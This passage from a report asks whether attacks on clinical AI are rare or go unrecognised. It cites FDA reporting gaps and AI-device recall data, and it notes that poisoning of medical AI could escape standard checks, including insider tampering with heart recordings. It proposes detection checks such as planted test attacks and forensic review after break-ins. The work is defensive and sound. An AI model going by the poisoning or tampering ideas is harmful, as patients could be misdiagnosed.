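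Staff also report more incidents when reporting is easier. According to *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals*, staff at one hospital filed five reports in 2010 and one in 2011. In 2012, after the hospital introduced an electronic system, they filed 30. The devices are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in a year, so easier reporting probably explains much of the increase.

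Software may be especially hard to find in the records. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports about software-only devices among 5.1 million in the FDA's database from 2015 to 2019. This could mean that the software was safe, that few patients encountered it, or that people seldom reported its faults. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

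Recalls offer a partial check on whether reports are missing. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, and manufacturers recalled 43 of them. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Some manufacturers may have found the faults before anyone else noticed, and the researchers may have missed some reports because they matched them by device name, which varies.

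### Are attacks rare, or do they go unrecognised?

Attackers may have little reason to manipulate clinical AI. A criminal can demand a ransom after encrypting a hospital's records, but has no obvious way to make money from hiding one patient's tumour. Technical difficulty probably doesn't stop them. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that 42% of the flaws it studied could be exploited remotely and 92% had low complexity. But these were ordinary software flaws, and an intruder would still need to know which image or setting to change.

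The best evidence that attacks could go unrecognised comes from Kramer and colleagues. By 2012, there were hundreds of confirmed reports of ordinary computer viruses on medical devices, yet their search of the FDA's recalls and adverse events found only one case connected with security or privacy, a misdirected patient record. A problem that hospitals already knew about was missing from the FDA's records. As a test, they also submitted a report of a software flaw in a defibrillator, and it took nine months to appear. The FDA's security rules have become much stricter since, but an altered scan is much harder to notice than a virus that stops a machine.

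*Veneno digital* (Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning in Abtahi and colleagues' review that poisoning could escape standard checks. It adds that privacy law limits the comparisons between hospitals that might reveal poisoning. The article draws on the same 41 studies as the review, so it adds no independent evidence that anyone has carried out an attack.

The explanation that attacks are rare seems more convincing for criminals who break into hospitals for money than for insiders. A clinic that altered its own heart recordings to justify unnecessary treatment would not need to break into anything, and it would profit only as long as nobody noticed, so we can infer least from an empty register about insiders like this.

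Some observations would help to decide between the two explanations:

| Check | Result that would suggest attacks are rare | Result that would suggest attacks go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Plant test attacks in many hospitals | Staff detect most of them but still find no real ones | Staff miss most of them |
| Compare archived scans with the scanners' original copies | Authorised changes explain every difference | Some scans have changes that nobody authorised |
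| Examine AI systems after a hospital break-in | Intruders had access but changed nothing | Investigators find altered images or settings that nobody had reported |
| Reopen old reports of wrong AI results, using the logs | Ordinary faults explain them | Some lead back to interference |

If reports of attacks rose after regulators introduced a better reporting form, investigators would still have to confirm the cases, because staff might start to blame attackers for ordinary errors.

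Examining AI systems after network break-ins would probably be the easiest check to start with, since hospitals already investigate ransomware attacks. They could add the AI's model files, settings and a sample of recent images to that investigation. A hospital that checked and found no tampering would have better evidence than an empty incident register, which can be empty because nobody checked.
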